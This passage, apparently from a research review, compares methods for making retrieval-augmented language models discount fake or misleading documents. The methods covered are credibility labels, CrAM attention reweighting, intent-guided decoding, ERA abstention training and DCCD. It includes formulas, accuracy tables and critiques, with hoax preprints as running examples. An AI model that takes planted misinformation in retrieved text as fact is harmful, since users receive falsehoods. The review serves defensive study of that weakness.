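A trust weight that only decides which documents enter the prompt doesn't change how the model reads them. Researchers have also tried to change how the model reads, either by training it further or by adjusting its calculations as it writes. The goal is for the model to discount bad documents while still using good ones, so a method has to be judged by its effect on both.

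### Labels and attention in 2024

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use credibility labels, an approach they call credibility-aware generation. They made about 15,000 training examples and used them as follows:

1. A retrieval model scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and software turned the scores into labels of high, medium or low credibility.
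2. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that took the labels into account.
3. Small Llama 2 and Mistral models learned to write these explanations from the question and the labelled text alone.

In training, "credibility" therefore meant relevance. The tests added age and origin. If *R* is a document's relevance level from 1 to 3, *S* is the level of its source, *T* is its age and *t* is the time after which such news goes stale, its label is

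$$C = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/t \rfloor,\ 1),\ S\big)$$

so a relevant, recent article from an unreliable source still gets the lowest level. The hardest test had 480 news questions with four options each, and three-quarters of the documents were fake. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No labels | With labels | Low-labelled documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1 | 40.8 | 29.1 |
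| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on similar data without labels | 32.9 | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to use labels | – | 44.2 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to use labels | – | 61.3 | – |

Guessing would give 25%. The training taught the models to use the labels but not to spot fakes, because the researchers had already given every fake the lowest source level. ChatGPT also reached 45.0% without extra training when the prompt asked it to analyse each document's content and label.

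The figures in the last column are surprisingly low, since removing the low-labelled documents should have removed every fake. This is probably because true articles that matched the question poorly also got low labels, so the filter removed some of them too. On three other sets of questions, labels that marked exactly the right passages raised the 7B Llama model's average accuracy from 46.6% to 61.0%.

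Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, used credibility scores without retraining the model. As a model writes, attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model calculates many sets of these weights in parallel, in components called attention heads. CrAM multiplies each weight *a* by a credibility factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$a_k' = \frac{a_k \bar{s}_k}{\sum_j a_j \bar{s}_j}, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

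Here *s* is the score of the document that contains the token, and tokens outside the documents have a factor of 1. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a fake document, 0.3 to a sound one and 0.2 to the question. If the fake document has the lower score, its share drops to 0, and the shares of the sound document and the question rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

CrAM changes only some heads. For each head, the researchers measured how much the probability of a known wrong answer fell when that head alone disregarded the fake, then chose the heads with the largest falls. Changing all 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B worked much worse, cutting accuracy on TriviaQA from 64.4% to 51.5%. These are the results for that model, as percentages of exactly correct answers:

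| Input and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 20.6 | 55.7 |
| Four sound passages | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| Four sound passages and one fake | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| The same five, with GPT-3.5's scores in the prompt | 24.2 | 49.5 |
| The same five, with low-scoring passages removed | 26.6 | 57.7 |
| The same five, CrAM with GPT-3.5's scores | 30.7 | 62.2 |
| The same five, CrAM with perfect scores | 36.9 | 64.4 |

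With perfect scores, the model did better on Natural Questions with a fake passage than without one, because the fakes mentioned the correct answer in order to deny it, for example by claiming that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein and not Roentgen. When the researchers replaced the correct answers in the fakes with "xxx", accuracy fell to 33.8%, about the same as with four sound passages.

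The credibility factor depends only on how a document's score compares with the others, so the lowest-scoring document always gets 0 and the highest always gets 1. If four sound passages scored 8, 9, 9 and 10, the chosen heads would disregard the first. And if a search returned only two hoax preprints, with scores of 1 and 2, the second would keep its full weight. The main tests always included at least one fake, so they don't show how much accuracy CrAM loses when every passage is sound.

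Both methods need someone else to supply the credibility scores. Adila and colleagues responded by estimating the scores from agreement between documents, which has the drawbacks already described. The three 2026 methods below don't need scores because they compare documents with the model's own knowledge or with one another.

### A document against the model's memory

Situated faithfulness means adjusting trust in a document to fit the evidence in it and the model's confidence in its own knowledge. Huang and colleagues proposed this goal in 2024. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested several ways to pursue it, including their own method, intent-guided decoding (IGD). IGD leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how it chooses each token:

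1. The model prepares to answer in three ways: from the full prompt, from the most relevant snippet of the documents, and from memory. The memory version averages three differently worded prompts.
2. If the memory answers are consistent, the model from memory prefers its own answer to the snippet's by a factor of at least three, and the full prompt doesn't favour the snippet's answer, IGD gives the memory answer.
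3. Otherwise, the model writes its answer token by token, with a correction wherever the snippet and memory versions disagree.

The correction is

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{full}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{snippet}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where *v* is a possible next token. A positive *λ* favours the document and a negative one favours memory. Suppose the choice is between "glue" and "cheese" as advice for a pizza. The full prompt gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the snippet 90% and 10%, and memory 10% and 90%. With *λ* at −0.5, the probability of "glue" falls from 60% to about 14%. With *λ* at +0.5, it rises to about 93%.

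The sign of *λ* depends partly on the user's instruction. Jin and colleagues used one prompt that asked for the factually correct answer and warned that the context might mislead, and another that asked the model to follow the context strictly. They then tested six sets of 500 questions, three with correct passages and three with misleading ones. These are average accuracies for Qwen3-32B under the first prompt:

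| Method | Correct passages | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 43.3% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary RAG | 84.7% | 17.3% |
| Model reasons about which to trust | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Rule based on the model's evaluation of its own answer | 60.2% | 64.0% |
| Several agents combine the evidence | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| IGD | 82.3% | 65.7% |

Poor decisions about trust can't explain the third row, because even a model that always chose its memory would be right about 43% of the time on the first group of questions, and one that always chose the document would do far better. Perhaps the model's explicit reasoning produced answers that the scoring software couldn't match to the reference answers, so the row is weak evidence against asking models to reason about trust.

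Here too, doubting bad documents means losing some good ones. For Qwen3-32B, IGD raises overall accuracy when more than about 5% of questions have misleading passages, compared with 25% for several agents and 34% for the rule. IGD's threshold for the other four models is between 9% and 15%. Even IGD might slightly lower overall accuracy on an ordinary company handbook, where misleading passages are probably rare.

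IGD can recover only what a model already knows, and it could make an assistant more credulous about an invented disease. Ignoring a later adjustment for reliability, the odds that it favours the document are

$$\frac{d}{1-d} \times \frac{r_{\text{snippet}}}{r_{\text{memory}}}$$

where *d* is 0.3 under the sceptical prompt and *r* measures how strongly each version favours a few particular next tokens. Asked what causes bixonimania, a model reading a hoax preprint might have an *r* of 0.9, while its memory, knowing nothing of the disease, might have 0.2. The odds are then about 1.9 to 1 in favour of the hoax, despite the sceptical prompt. The result would be different if the model confidently remembered that no such disease exists.

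Under the strict prompt, IGD is meant to make the model follow documents more closely, including false ones. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's false answer 63% of the time with ordinary RAG and 81% with IGD. This suits a user who wants to know what a document says, but an assistant that wrongly inferred that intention would repeat hoaxes more often.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

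When neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answer, choosing between them can't help. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, trained models to abstain in such cases. They sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer, which they defined as answering correctly ten times out of ten without documents, and by whether the retrieved passages contained it. The preferred responses were:

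| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows** | Give the answer | Give the answer from memory |
| **Model doesn't know** | Take the answer from the passages | Say "I don't know" |

Training then makes the preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely. The rejected responses in the bottom-right cell include even the correct answer, so that the model learns not to make lucky guesses.

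ERA also gives some examples more weight. Two small added components each estimate which cell a question belongs in. One uses the question alone and the other also uses the passages. Each divides a total belief of 1 between "supported" (*S*), "unsupported" (*U*) and "uncertain" (*Ω*). Their disagreement and the resulting weight are

$$\kappa = S_1U_2 + U_1S_2, \qquad w = 1 + \kappa(1-\Omega_2)$$

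where 1 marks the component that has only the question and 2 the one that also has the passages. If the first gives beliefs of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the second gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, then *κ* is 0.57 and the example counts about one and a half times as much as usual.

Shin and colleagues describe *κ* as the conflict between the model's knowledge and the retrieved evidence. But they define "supported" to mean only that the passages contain the answer, and the first component guesses whether they do without seeing the passages. A high *κ* therefore doesn't have to mean that a passage contradicts anything the model knows.

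They trained on 5,000 examples and tested on 3,000, with three Wikipedia passages per question. The table compares ERA with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that uses the same four cells.

| Measure | Qwen3 8B, DTA | Qwen3 8B, ERA | Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | Llama 3.1 8B, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 43.6% | 62.2% | 49.0% | 53.7% |
| Correct when only the passages had the answer | 31.9% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
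| Unanswerable questions declined | 47.6% | 40.8% | 59.6% | 75.9% |

ERA improved every figure for Llama, but Qwen still answered 59% of the questions it should have declined, more than with DTA. It is hard to judge how much accuracy ERA loses on honest documents, because the comparison leaves out ordinary RAG with no abstention method. It does seem to lose some. When only the passages had the answer, Llama got 39.2% right with a simple rule that made it abstain if its answer had a low average probability, slightly more than with ERA.

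Abstaining is still the best response to a hoax in a data void. A fake paper lacks the correct answer, so it would count as a bad passage, and ERA's training explicitly rejects answers derived from bad passages. But the passages used in that training came from Wikipedia and were mostly just unhelpful. A model that learns to abstain when passages don't address the question might still answer from a fake paper that addresses it perfectly.

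### Documents against one another

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, deal with documents that disagree about something the model can't know, such as a company's private figures. Their method, DCCD, first shows the model each document alone and asks whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The document's first score, *q*, is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". A second score, *c*, is higher when the document leaves the model more certain of the next token. At each token, the software finds the documents with the highest and lowest *q* + *c* and calculates

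$$\log p_{\text{all}}(v) + \varepsilon\big[\log p_{\text{high}}(v) - \log p_{\text{low}}(v)\big]$$

for each possible token *v*, then picks the token with the largest value. The strength *ε* is the difference between the two documents' combined scores, up to a maximum of 1.

The researchers built a test from 568 invented company facts, such as a supermarket's reduction in food waste. In the version with five documents, one had the correct answer, one had a false answer, one was outdated and two were irrelevant. DCCD raised accuracy from 11.4% to 16.7% for Qwen3.5 2B, from 17.8% to 21.5% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 15.0% to 20.3% for Phi-3 medium.

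These figures are very low, given that picking at random among the three documents that give an answer would be right a third of the time. They are low partly because only the first sentence of each answer was scored. In one example with ten documents, Qwen3.5 2B with ordinary decoding began its answer by reporting "a discrepancy regarding the specific date of the incident". The grader marked this wrong, although a careful reader would want to know about the discrepancy. Some of DCCD's improvement may therefore come from making models commit to an answer rather than from helping them choose documents better.

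DCCD seems to lose little accuracy on ordinary documents. It matched or beat ordinary decoding on four standard sets of questions, though the gains were often less than a percentage point. It takes about 1.2 to 1.7 times as much computing time with five documents and 1.5 to 2.5 times as much with ten.

But neither score measures credibility. A bixonimania preprint contains plenty of information about the supposed cause of the disease, so it would probably score high on *q* despite its jokes. If the preprint were the only document, the highest- and lowest-scoring documents would be the same, the two terms in brackets would cancel, and DCCD would have no effect.

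### Tests without obvious fakes

The false passages in these studies were mostly designed to be believable. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for logical text in the style of CNN news, and Pan and colleagues used generated articles and tweets. Li and colleagues had a model reject any false document that was "obviously absurd". Their false documents contain weak warning signs, such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard", but honest coworkers also use these phrases.

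Some of Jin and colleagues' misleading passages were made by substituting one answer for another, which can produce odd results, as in the "Amritsar, Illinois" example. ERA's test on recent events is harder to classify because the main text describes passages with altered names, while the appendix describes passages that omit the answer. None of these descriptions mentions invented terminology or open admissions of fabrication.

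Believable fakes are a sensible choice for studying deliberate misinformation, and a method that works on them might work even better on crude ones. This is likely when the absurdity contradicts the model's existing knowledge, as with glue on pizza, because IGD relies on that contradiction. It is less likely for an invented disease, because the model has no specific knowledge of it. It is doubtful for a paper that contains a statement that it is made up, because DCCD checks whether a document answers the question and IGD's snippet would probably omit the statement.

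A direct test could use four versions of each passage: a sound one, a believable fake, the same fake with an admission that it is made up, and a sound one that uses the word "fictional" for an innocent reason, such as describing a film. A model that reads critically should trust the fake much less when it includes the admission, and should trust the sound passage no less when it includes the word "fictional". The second comparison would catch models that had only learned to avoid certain words.

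### Checking each source alone

In all these methods, judging sources remains closely tied to combining them. A model could instead inspect each source separately first, with no other task. Pradhan and Goley's study gives good reason to expect this to help. The models in it found flaws in the analyst's message when they reviewed it by itself but largely overlooked them when combining it with other sources.

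The GPT-3.5 scores in the CrAM study are a fairly direct test of whether a model can tell sound passages from fakes. GPT-3.5 used its own knowledge to rate each passage's authenticity from 0 to 10, without seeing the question or the other passages. In a random pair of one sound passage and one fake, the sound passage would have the higher score about 80% of the time, counting ties as half.

Across three models and two sets of questions, removing the low-scoring passages recovered between 62% and 81% of the accuracy lost to the fake. Using the same scores to adjust attention added only another 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from the separate check. Writing the scores into the prompt was much less reliable, and lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 28.0% to 20.5%.

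GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models are much better at rejecting nonsense. False alarms are still a serious problem, as Zhang and Stadie's test on news articles showed. How much this matters depends on how many other sources there are. If a checker wrongly rejects a share *f* of sound sources, its mistakes are independent and any one sound source is enough to answer a question, the chance that it rejects all *n* of them is

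$$f^n$$

If the checker wrongly rejects 20% of sound sources (*f* = 0.2), a question with five sound sources would lose them all about 0.03% of the time, while a question with only one would lose it 20% of the time. A strict check therefore does little harm on common topics but much more on new or obscure ones. Obscure topics are also where a hoax is most likely to have no sound sources competing with it. The checker's mistakes may not be independent, since an unfamiliar but genuine drug name could make it reject every article about that drug.

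For that reason, it may be better for the checker to report its findings than to give only a score. "The results section states that the paper is made up" is a reason to discard a source, while "the term is unfamiliar" is a reason to search further. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that some models will use such facts if the prompt restates them with a rule for weighing them. The checker would also need the whole document, including its funding statement and any retraction notice.
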